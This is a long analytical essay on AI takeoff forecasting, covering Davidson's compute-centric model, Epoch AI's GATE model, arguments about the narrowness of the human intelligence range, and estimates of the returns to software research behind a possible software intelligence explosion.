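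The two most influential inputs were both guesses. The training requirement came from Cotra's comparisons with biology, and Davidson called the gap very uncertain. The inputs about research had more data behind them, though Davidson described his figure for past growth in software spending as shaky. Most measurements showed software efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming that it had doubled every 2.5 years for the kind of training that mattered.

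The reviewer who made the Everest comparison found that he could easily move the date by changing the inputs, but that to get rid of the explosion he needed values that seemed inconsistent with what economists had observed elsewhere. This is some reassurance that the result doesn't depend on one lucky guess. It is weaker evidence about the real world, because an equation with strong feedback produces an explosion for many input values, as Solomonoff's did for any budget above zero.

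A wider gap makes takeoff longer. If the difficulty of human-level AI stays the same, it also makes human-level AI arrive sooner, because AI good enough to help with research appears earlier. In the companion post, Davidson reported that making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by about three years.

### Limits, objections and replies

The model assumes that some amount of computing power, however large, would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms. Better algorithms only lower that amount, so the model cannot represent a case where human-level AI needs an entirely new approach. Davidson also did not model training data as a separate input, and noted that takeoff could be slower if good data takes a long time to gather, or faster if it doesn't. He assumed that organisations deploy AI without delay, and that people move to other tasks as soon as AI takes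 over their old ones.

One reader pointed out that the model ignores whether companies can make enough money from AI to justify the spending, and Davidson agreed that this was a significant weakness. The same reader worried that the argument would also have predicted a takeoff from the Industrial Revolution, which may have automated 70% of earlier work without causing one. Davidson accepted the comparison but didn't think it undermined his report. He used a similar one himself as a reason to expect a slow takeoff, since simple machines had replaced most of the work people did in 1700 without coming close to replacing the rest.

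Another reviewer gave five reasons to expect later dates, including a shortage of good training data, language models' weakness at abstract reasoning, and a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan that would cut off the supply of advanced chips. Davidson replied that AI-generated data might turn out better than random internet text and that abstract reasoning might emerge with scale. He conceded that his assumptions about economic growth were unrealistic but doubted that they mattered much, since the share of output invested in AI has a larger effect than total output.

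The same reviewer thought Davidson had underestimated how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Lowering the duplication parameter from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045 on the best-guess settings. Davidson answered that human fields face rising salaries and hire less able people as they grow, and that neither problem applies to copies of an AI. He added that if duplication is severe, developers could run fewer copies at higher speed. Hanson and Yudkowsky had arrived at the same distinction between faster researchers and more researchers in 2008, but in Davidson's model it had a measurable effect on the forecast.

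Someone who read the code made a more technical criticism. The model sets the requirement for every level of automation from two inputs, the requirement for full automation and the size of the gap. If a user raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10^36 to 10^39 operations but leaves the 20% mark at 10^32, the code lowers the requirement for automating 5% of tasks about twelvefold. Investors then wake up to AI's potential roughly two and a half years earlier, even though the user changed their mind only about the hardest tasks. Davidson replied that if tasks are more spread out above the 20% mark, one should expect them to be more spread out below it too. This is a reasonable default, but few visitors to the website would know they had accepted it.

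The critic's larger complaint was that Davidson treated relationships inside the model as lessons about the world. He had presented the link between slower takeoff and earlier human-level AI as a lesson even for people who rejected the framework. The link holds if only the gap changes, but a difficulty in automating research could both widen the gap and make partial automation less useful. When the critic made both changes in Davidson's own model, and didn't let AI make up for smaller training runs by thinking longer, takeoff was slower and finished later. This criticism seems right, and it applies to any forecast made by changing one input at a time.

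Davidson's model nevertheless kept its standing. A later comment under the companion post called it "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

### GATE

In March 2025, Epoch AI published a successor, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model). It keeps Davidson's chain from spending to effective compute to automated tasks to output, and the gap is still an important input. The main change is to investment. Davidson chose the growth rates of spending himself, but in GATE an imaginary planner decides each year how much of the world's output people consume and how much goes into chips, AI research and other equipment. The planner tries to maximize the total value of consumption over time, counting later consumption for less, so it invests heavily now if AI will soon bring high returns.

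GATE also makes rapid expansion expensive, so doubling the supply of chips in one year costs more than doubling it over five. In an optional extension, the planner is uncertain how much compute automation requires, and adjusts its investment as it learns from the number of tasks AI has automated so far.

Epoch AI reported that optimal AI investment for 2025 came out at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value. The sceptical podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* highlighted the default scenario's forecast of 23% growth in the world economy in 2027, more than seven times its recent rate.

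These figures are weak forecasts of what companies will do because they describe the choices of a planner who trusts the model. Companies cannot capture all the value their AI creates, and they know less than the planner about the returns. Epoch AI later listed fitting the model to real data as remaining work.

The economist Ben Golub praised GATE for taking physical limits and human bottlenecks seriously. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought it improved on Davidson's model in showing how income from AI pays for more chip factories, but objected that it effectively ignored AI that works faster or better than people. In GATE, the main use of a larger training run is to automate more human tasks, so training stops once AI can do them all. Greenblatt found that even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely. He and the podcast's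 hosts could both be right, since GATE's estimates can be too high for investment before full automation and too low for progress afterwards.

*GATE* deliberately leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI itself, partly because including it would often make growth accelerate without limit, and the model's planner can't choose between futures with infinite consumption. Like Davidson's model, *GATE* has no separate input for data.

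### The record since 2023

Davidson's inputs now look too cautious, especially those about human effort. In his best-guess scenario, investors recognized AI's potential around 2034, when it could add about $3 trillion a year to world output. In 2023, the Everest reviewer already thought this was far too late. The $500 billion Stargate commitment came less than two years after Davidson's summary put investment in AI software and hardware in the tens of billions.

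Effective compute has also grown faster than Davidson expected. Epoch estimates that it grows 10.7-fold a year, or just over one order of magnitude, while Davidson expected 0.7 orders of magnitude a year in the fastest phase without AI automation. At Epoch's rate, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take less than four years, about half the time in his simple calculation, before counting any help from AI.

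The largest error was in software. Epoch's estimate of threefold yearly gains means efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months. In Davidson's simulations, the median doubling time doesn't get that short until less than two years before full automation. Most of the difference comes from his assumption that software started out improving slowly, which he acknowledged was conservative, so the faster doubling doesn't mean full automation is less than two years away.

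The median date of 2043 now looks too late for the same reasons. The largest training run in 2022 used about 3×10^24 operations. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year from there, it would reach Davidson's 10^36 in about 2033, a decade before his median, even without any acceleration from AI. The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that 10^36 is the right target, and neither is certain.

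Davidson expected that developers could make up for smaller training runs by giving AI more computing time per problem, and this part of the model has held up well. He estimated that doing so could lower the training requirement by one to three orders of magnitude, and including it brought his best-guess date forward by about five years. OpenAI later cited extra computing time per answer as one reason for its gold-medal score at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad.

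The three-year estimate for takeoff itself is much harder to check. By Davidson's definition, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and the *Takeoff speeds report* warned that this is not straightforward to measure. Without a start date, we couldn't tell how long takeoff had lasted, even after full automation arrived.

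## The effective-compute gap and the claim that the human range is narrow

Davidson's effective-compute gap quantifies an older argument about brains. Human and chimpanzee brains are similar, and any two human brains are even more similar. Yet humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees have no science. If small differences in design can produce such large differences in ability, a few more improvements might take an AI from chimpanzee level to well beyond the best human scientists, crossing the whole range of human ability almost at once.

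Yudkowsky illustrated the claim that the human range is narrow with a line in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all sit near the left end, the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. He argued that the two people have the same brain parts and that Einstein had at most minor genetic advantages. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already objected, on seeing the diagram at a 2006 conference, that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky thought the difference between people looks large only because people never deal socially with any other kind of mind.

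The blogger Scott Alexander spelled out what this would mean for forecasts in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. But a forecast depends on how much work it takes to get from one brain design to another, and Yudkowsky's line measures only how much the designs differ.

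### How much of the human advantage is culture

In 2013 Yudkowsky looked for that second quantity in human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thought most of the difference in ability came from better algorithms. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if size alone had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner. He also noted that more efficient algorithms could have let the brain shrink and save energy, but it grew, which suggests that they made extra brain tissue more valuable. He admitted this gave him very little to calculate with.

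One objection is that much of the human advantage over chimpanzees comes from a far larger population and from language, which lets people build on one another's discoveries, rather than from individual brains. If learning to accumulate knowledge was a threshold that humans crossed once, AI can't get the same gain by crossing it again. Yudkowsky replied that humans might be only 1% of the way past the threshold, since they can't copy skills directly from one brain to another as AIs could. But he acknowledged that going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to perfect sharing. Language models make the objection stronger, because they learn from an enormous stock of human writing and so start with much of what culture provides.

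Christiano had given a different reply in 2018, that natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for science or technology. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked why no other animal has developed much culture, and gave rough probabilities for three explanations:

- Culture may become useful only once an animal has other abilities (40%). If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill survives about 10 generations on average. At 95% it survives about 20, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long knowledge lasts.
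- Culture may be useful much earlier, but evolution has trouble selecting for it (45%). Language is no help to the only animal that can speak, and listeners need some reason to trust what they hear.
- The necessary mental skills may simply be complicated (15%).

Only the second explanation clearly supports Christiano, because AI developers could select for abilities that evolution neglected. Ngo doubted that they would always do so, and gave a 30% chance that they would continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems. One commenter answered that progress would be gradual as long as developers kept choosing more useful systems, even if they weren't clever. This seems right for abilities that customers pay for, but not for an ability that has no value until it is nearly complete.

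### Decades to cross the human range

Games offered a more direct test. Alexander at first found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, partly because Go programs had overtaken the best professionals so quickly. He changed his mind after reading Katja Grace's work at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first beginner-level program to 1957 and the first with a higher rating than any human to 2006. The group also studied English draughts, Go, StarCraft, and image classification.

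| Task | Range crossed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
| ImageNet image classification | Untrained to trained human | 3 |

These times count against the claim that the human range is always narrow, but they depend on the starting skill level. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that AI took only two or three years to go from lower champion level to beating the best players at Jeopardy. Davidson argued that takeoff might be faster than the games suggest, partly because beginner level is a poor starting point for economic forecasts, since nobody pays beginners to play chess. He added that most of the game programs used older methods, attracted less investment and had no AI helping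 to improve them.

AI Impacts also explained why similar brains can differ so much in ability. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, and harmful mutations may do the same to brains. But this doesn't mean that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Runners have nearly identical bodies too, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. So the similarity between Einstein's brain and anyone else's is weak evidence of how hard it is to improve an AI from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's.

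Alexander thought humans might be so far above other animals that even the differences between people are large. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that took five years to reach chimpanzee level and kept gaining points at the same rate would need 37 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. Such slow progress fits the chess record, but Alexander worried that if evolution raised intelligence that far in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up.

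### Davidson's evidence for the size of the gap

Davidson replaces the village idiot with AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and Einstein with AI that can do all of them. His *Takeoff speeds report* rates each line of evidence from 1 to 5 by how much weight he gave it.

| Evidence | Suggested gap, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size across species | About 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
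| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Gains from scale within one area | About 5 | 3 |
| Differences between areas | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Length of the tasks used in training | More than 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| Compute needed for human-level AI | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Abilities of existing AI | Tightens the upper limit | 3 |

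To compare species, Davidson estimated that a human brain has about three times the processing power of a chimpanzee's, and allowed another factor of three for better algorithms. Together, these make a human brain equivalent to a chimpanzee brain about ten times as large. Developers usually increase a language model's training data in proportion to its size, so training compute rises with the square of model size. A tenfold larger model therefore takes 100 times the compute, a gap of two orders of magnitude. Counting the computation a brain performs while growing up instead gives a gap of one order of magnitude. The same methods give a gap of four to six orders of magnitude between rats and humans, assuming rats could do 20% of human tasks if evolution had selected them for it.

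The comparison between people starts from studies suggesting that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Twenty-four such increases make a brain about ten times as large and add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. Squaring the tenfold difference, as before, gives two orders of magnitude, while more aggressive assumptions give only half an order of magnitude. Davidson called this extrapolation heroic because no human has a brain ten times the usual size. Yudkowsky had also warned that childhood nutrition and illness could explain part of the link between brain size and IQ.

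Both comparisons assume that ability rises evenly across all tasks. But a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally. Because AI can be far ahead on some tasks and far behind on others, Davidson raised his brain-based estimates to between two and three.

Evidence from machine learning suggested a wider gap. GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them, a gap of five orders of magnitude. He lowered the estimate to four because newer training methods get more from each increase in compute, then raised it again because the economy involves more than language.

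The figure for Go is much smaller. The best player's rating is about 2,800 points above an intermediate amateur's, and each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to AlphaGo's rating. Covering the difference would therefore take four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude. Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range, so a slow crossing doesn't necessarily mean a large gap in compute.

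To estimate how much difficulty varies between tasks, Davidson used forecasts of language-model scores on a set of standard tests. The forecasts implied that models would need four or five orders of magnitude more compute to pass 90% on the last test than on the first. He reduced this to three to account for better training methods, then added two because real jobs vary more than tests do. AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, also took about 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-1, a language model of similar size. Training on tasks that last a month instead of ten seconds could by itself add five orders of magnitude, though Davidson gave this argument little weight.

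The difficulty of automating part of a job has the opposite effect. Davidson imagined 100 small tasks, with each job needing 90 of them. Suppose AI learns the tasks in random order, but a company can't reorganise a job around AI until AI can do 80 of the job's 90 tasks. On average, that happens when AI has learned about 89 of the 100 tasks. Most jobs then go from no automation to full automation while AI learns the last 11.

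Finally, the gap has to fit between existing AI and human-level AI, which limits it to 11.5 orders of magnitude on Davidson's median figures. He thought even an AI trained with 10^27 operations couldn't do 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to nine. If human-level AI took only 10^30 operations to train, his best guess for the gap would fall to two or three orders of magnitude.

Evidence from brains suggests a gap of about one to three, and the unevenness of AI suggests five or more. His best guess of four is a compromise between the two. He chose both that figure and his range of one to eight by judgement, not calculation.

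### From a gap to a number of years

If effective compute always grew by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, takeoff time would be proportional to the gap. But AI speeds up research through automation as it crosses the gap. The effect of the gap's width on takeoff time then depends on what drives the speedup, as two simplified examples show.

| Gap, in orders of magnitude | Years at constant speed | Years if speed depends on the share of tasks automated | Years if each order of magnitude takes half as long as the last |
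|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 16 | 6.4 | 4.0 |

The third column assumes that the share of tasks AI can do rises evenly from 20% to 100% across the gap. It also assumes that automating a share x of the tasks makes all progress 1/(1−x) times as fast, which is the smallest speedup Davidson's rule allows. Takeoff then takes 40% as long as it would without the speedup, whatever the size of the gap, but progress is much faster near the end. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, the first two take 2.4 years and the last two take less than ten months.

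In the last column, the speedup depends on effective compute, for instance because developers can run more copies of their AI. Once the gap is above about four orders of magnitude, its size then hardly matters, since the later orders of magnitude take almost no time. Davidson's full model includes both kinds of feedback, along with diminishing returns that slow them down.

Even without automation, a narrow gap can also be crossed quickly, because using a larger share of the world's chips soon covers about one order of magnitude. Davidson therefore estimated that a gap of two orders of magnitude would take only two or three years. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, he also varied the speed. A gap of one order of magnitude takes six months if progress is two orders of magnitude a year, while a gap of eight takes 16 years if progress is half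 an order of magnitude a year.

### What changes in translation

The claim that the effective-compute gap is narrow differs slightly from the claim that the human range is narrow. Because Davidson weights tasks by economic value, an AI that replaces many office workers scores higher than one that makes a great discovery in an unpaid field. The AI that does 100% of tasks can also be a collection of specialised systems. Yudkowsky had ruled out that outcome in 2008, but it counts as a completed takeoff in Davidson's model.

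Yudkowsky thought most of the human advantage over chimpanzees came from better algorithms, and took this as a reason to expect a fast takeoff. Davidson measures the gap with algorithms held at their 2020 level, so he has to convert any difference due to better algorithms into extra compute. His gap therefore widens as more of the human advantage is attributed to algorithms. He allowed a factor of three for human algorithms. If the true factor were 100, a human brain would be equivalent to a chimpanzee brain enlarged 300 times, and the gap would be about five orders of magnitude instead of two.

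Yudkowsky could still be right about speed, because a better algorithm might cross a wide gap in one step. If someone found a method that made every chip 10,000 times as useful for training AI, effective compute would rise by four orders of magnitude at once. Davidson acknowledged that a narrow gap doesn't describe some sudden jumps. His estimate measures the distance between two levels of ability, but much of the old argument was about how suddenly someone might find a way to cross it.

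Both versions also need a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, notes that talk of intelligence growing exponentially makes sense only if intelligences can be ranked. Davidson's percentage of tasks provides a ranking, but it can give the same score to two AIs with completely different abilities.

### Looking for the gap in worker ratings

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test of how evenly AI is improving, reported in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had 41 language models attempt more than 6,000 kinds of work task, and people with experience of each job rated the answers. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

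Across all the models, 60% of answers met this standard. Success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair work. Longer tasks were only slightly harder. The success rate was about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that took people ten times as long. For the leading models, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in mid-2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025, when the data end. Mertens and colleagues concluded that AI was improving gradually across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of it suddenly mastering one group after another.

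This looks like evidence for a wide gap, though that depends on how success rates translate into automation. If the share of work AI can automate equals its success rate, going from 20% to 90% automation requires the failure rate to fall from 80% to 10%, which is three halvings. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so this would take about seven to eight years. Epoch estimates that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, which would make the gap roughly seven to nine orders of magnitude, at or above the top of Davidson's range.

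According to Mertens and colleagues, the length of task that AI could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. At that rate, AI would reach 95% success on ten-hour tasks only about 18 months after reaching it on six-minute tasks, an effective-compute gap of about 1.5 orders of magnitude. The true gap would be larger, because tasks differ in more than length. But if companies automate a task only when AI succeeds at it 95% of the time, the same gradual improvement could still produce a sudden wave of automation.

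It is also unclear whether AI has already passed Davidson's 20% mark. If the kinds of task in the survey account for 40% of the pay for cognitive work, and success rates are treated as shares of tasks, the 60% of answers that were good enough to use would put AI at 24%. Counting only the 27% of answers that were better than an average worker's would put it at 11%. The survey also excluded tasks on which GPT-4 predicted that a language model would save less than 10% of a worker's time, which are probably the ones AI will automate last. Measuring Davidson's gap would require testing those tasks too, and the gap's upper end would remain unknown until AI could do all of them.

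## Returns to software research as the central parameter

The returns to software research, r, measure how much software improves as the effort put into improving it rises. Once AI has crossed Davidson's effective-compute gap and can do all of AI research, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1, even without new chips. Otherwise it slows down, however many AI researchers there are. Much of the recent argument about a software intelligence explosion is about whether r is above 1.

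### Where the threshold comes from

Jones's equation for research is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is now the software level and L is the amount of research labour. Suppose AI systems supply all the labour and run on a fixed stock of chips, c. If we measure A by how much research work a given chip can do, then

L = c × A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × c^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

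This is the basic takeoff equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Better software adds labour, which raises p by λ, but it also uses up the easy improvements, which lowers p by β. Growth accelerates when p is above 1, which requires λ to be larger than β, or equivalently r = λ/β to be above 1.

The size of a fixed stock of chips affects only the constant multiplier in the equation. With λ at 1, ten times as many chips would make research ten times as fast, but wouldn't change whether it then speeds up or slows down. If the stock kept growing, though, research labour would grow faster than software, and progress could accelerate even with r somewhat below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which derives the same threshold, therefore treats fixed compute as a conservative assumption. It also points out that the derivation counts only cognitive labour. If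 progress depends on compute-heavy experiments, the equation overstates how easily an explosion could happen.

Ord and some others use r for the exponent instead of the returns to research. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, but they differ at other values. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the returns to research are 2 and the exponent is 1.3.

### How much difference r makes

In this model, each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If β is 1, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last when r is 1.2, and 1.15 times as long when r is 0.8.

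| Doublings of software | Total time if r = 0.8 | Total time if r = 1 | Total time if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 20 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 17 months |
| 20 | 25 years | 5 years | 22 months |
| Infinitely many | Never | Never | 23 months |

The last row is an idealization, since software can't improve forever, so the row above it is more useful. Twenty doublings, the total in Hanson's twenty-insights example, take either 22 months or 25 years, depending on whether returns are above or below 1. Over the first five doublings, however, the two cases differ by only about eight months.

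The speed depends on the individual values of λ and β, not just on their ratio r. If β is 1, an r of 1.2 requires λ to be 1.2, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Researchers usually get in one another's way, so λ is more likely to be below 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and all the doublings take 45 months in total, compared with 23 in the first case.

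### Estimating r from past research

The simplest estimate of r divides the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. If both grow exponentially, Jones's equation holds only if λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software, so the ratio of the growth rates equals λ/β, which is r. In the US economy, for example, productivity grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew 5.15%, which puts r at about 0.27.

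Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method. It can go badly wrong when a field hasn't settled into steady growth. If a field's staff never grows but easy improvements remain, its software keeps getting better. The method then divides software's growth rate by zero, so its estimate of returns is infinite whatever the true value of r is.

Erdil and colleagues' best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much each new version raises its playing strength, and Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement. They measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran each day on proposed changes. The resulting data had 255 measurements of progress between 2013 and 2024 and showed a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish began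 to use a small neural network to judge positions.

They then fitted a version of Jones's equation that allows for random variation and occasional jumps. The best fit had λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, for an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, slightly below the threshold of 1. The naive method would have given 2.4, because Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year while testing grew 23%. A loop with the best-fit values would slow down only gradually, with each doubling taking about 6% longer than the last, and the data can't rule out an r above 1.

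For four other kinds of software, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers on the subject. Because they had so little data, they used Bayesian inference. They started with a wide range of plausible values for r, from 0.03 to 37.5, and narrowed it to those that fit the observed rate.

| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
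|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

(Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.)

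All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. That estimate also has the weakest data. Its two-year doubling time combines the usual two-year doubling for hardware with a paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. The derivation requires the amount of research a chip can do, which the two estimates closest to modern AI don't quite measure. The computer-vision figure measures how little compute it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how little practice a system needs.

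Epoch AI gave the chess result more weight than the others because the data were better, and concluded that there was no strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone. I think that conclusion was fair in 2024, but chess programs are a narrow product that a small community had been improving for years. Whether the returns to research on them tell us much about language models is a matter of judgement, which a better statistical method doesn't help with.

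### From 1.4 to 1.2, by way of 4

In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson used the 2024 estimates to argue that a software intelligence explosion was plausible. They described r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and argued that it could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI had automated AI research. That August, Davidson and Houlden estimated how fast and how large such an explosion would be in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

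Their model adds computing power for experiments to Jones's equation. In their best guess, labour and experiments each account for half of the research input. With experiments held fixed, λ shrinks from 0.6 to an effective 0.3. They set β at 0.25, which puts r at 0.3/0.25, or 1.2. (If labour were the only input, their formula would reduce to the one above.)

They started from the 2024 figure for computer vision and adjusted it five times:

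| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve AI after its main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to try ideas on | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

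The largest upward adjustment comes from their definition of software. They count any improvement as a doubling of software if it is as useful for research as running twice as many copies of the AI. Doubling training efficiency lets a developer build a more capable model, and small machine-learning experiments suggested that this was as useful as about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies. They chose a value of 2, since studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Without this adjustment, the calculation gives 0.6, and progress slows down instead of speeding up.

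Davidson and Houlden lowered the computer-vision estimate from 3 to 1.7 by replacing its nine-month doubling time with the 16 months from the image-recognition study that Cotra had used. They chose the slower figure because, with a fixed stock of chips, researchers can't keep moving to larger systems where nobody has looked for easy gains yet.

The final estimate is close to the starting one, but only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Davidson and Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6 to reflect the uncertainty. That distribution gives a 58% chance that progress initially accelerates.

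### How much progress fits into a year

The other two main inputs are the size of the first speedup and the distance to the limits of software. The model starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour suddenly rises 900-fold.

Davidson and Houlden assumed that this would make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. They drew partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose direct answers implied a speedup of about 10. When asked about each source of speedup separately, the same researchers gave answers that implied 28. The equation gives 15, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by only 2.8, while making them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below all three figures, partly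 because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

To estimate how far software could improve, they compared AI with a human brain. They guessed that the first fully automated research system would take about 10^28 operations to train, whereas a human brain performs perhaps 10^24 by adulthood. Matching human learning would therefore be an improvement of about four orders of magnitude, which they widened to between two and six. They added another four to ten for ways AI could learn better than people do. For example, a human expert spends only part of the day studying relevant material, and AIs could share what they learn directly. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. They called this estimate a massive remaining uncertainty.

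The model also makes r fall steadily, reaching zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit, after which progress slows. With the median limit, progress therefore accelerates for just under two orders of magnitude of improvement.

A fourth input, how strongly extra labour speeds up research, matters less to the size of the explosion but affects how sharply progress accelerates. The simulations drew all four at random many times, with these results:

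| Amount of AI progress, at the recent pace | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the first column to 60% and 20%. They conclude that a year could easily bring more than three times the usual progress and might bring more than ten times, but would not bring 30 times without a major change in how AI works.

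The assumed initial speedup largely determines the one-year results. In the model, half of recent AI progress comes from software and half from computing power. If computing power stays fixed, software must therefore improve six times as fast as before to fit three years of progress into one. Under the assumed range, there is already a 60% chance that the initial speedup is at least sixfold, and a 17% chance that it is at least twentyfold, enough to fit ten years of progress into one. A model in which AI kept up its initial pace, with no acceleration, slowdown or limit, would give almost the same one-year results.

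The best-known figures depend mainly on the guess about the first speedup because, across all the simulations, the runs that slow down or reach the limit roughly offset those that accelerate. The value of r matters more for short bursts. If the pace stayed constant, the chance of fitting three years of progress into four months would be 21% instead of 41%, and fitting in ten years would be impossible.

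The results barely change in a variant where AI companies have to retrain each new system from scratch, and do it faster as progress accelerates. In another variant, the simulation starts with existing AI and automation builds up gradually, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. This variant uses a median r of 1.7 and a more distant limit, because developers haven't yet made the improvements that would come on the way to full automation.

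Neither variant accounts for a company pausing to check that its AI is safe or models how the AI would improve software. Davidson and Houlden described their work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and said they had little confidence in the specific numbers.

### Why the historical record can't settle r

Estimating r from history requires working out what caused past progress, but the likely causes grew together. AI companies hired more researchers while giving them far more computing power. Several explanations therefore fit the same data, and more data of the same kind won't separate them. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

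Epoch AI's later figures for OpenAI show how much this matters. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. These three growth rates are consistent with very different values of r:

| Assumed cause of software progress | r while compute grows as before | r with compute fixed |
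|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| One third researchers, two thirds compute | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Compute only | 0.85 | 0 |

Epoch AI preferred the middle row. It based the split on OpenAI's research budget, reasoning that a company in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to what that input contributes. If that is right, an explosion without new chips looks unlikely. But the calculation also relies on an assumption about how well researchers can make up for missing compute, a question that *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes as hotly debated.

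The problem is more extreme in data on the US economy, where research effort and productivity rose so closely together that their correlation was 0.974. According to Erdil and colleagues, 67 years of data therefore provide about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. They could not rule out, at the usual significance level, that research effort had no effect on productivity. Their result weakens Bloom and colleagues' evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Research may still drive growth, but these data alone are not enough reason to believe it.

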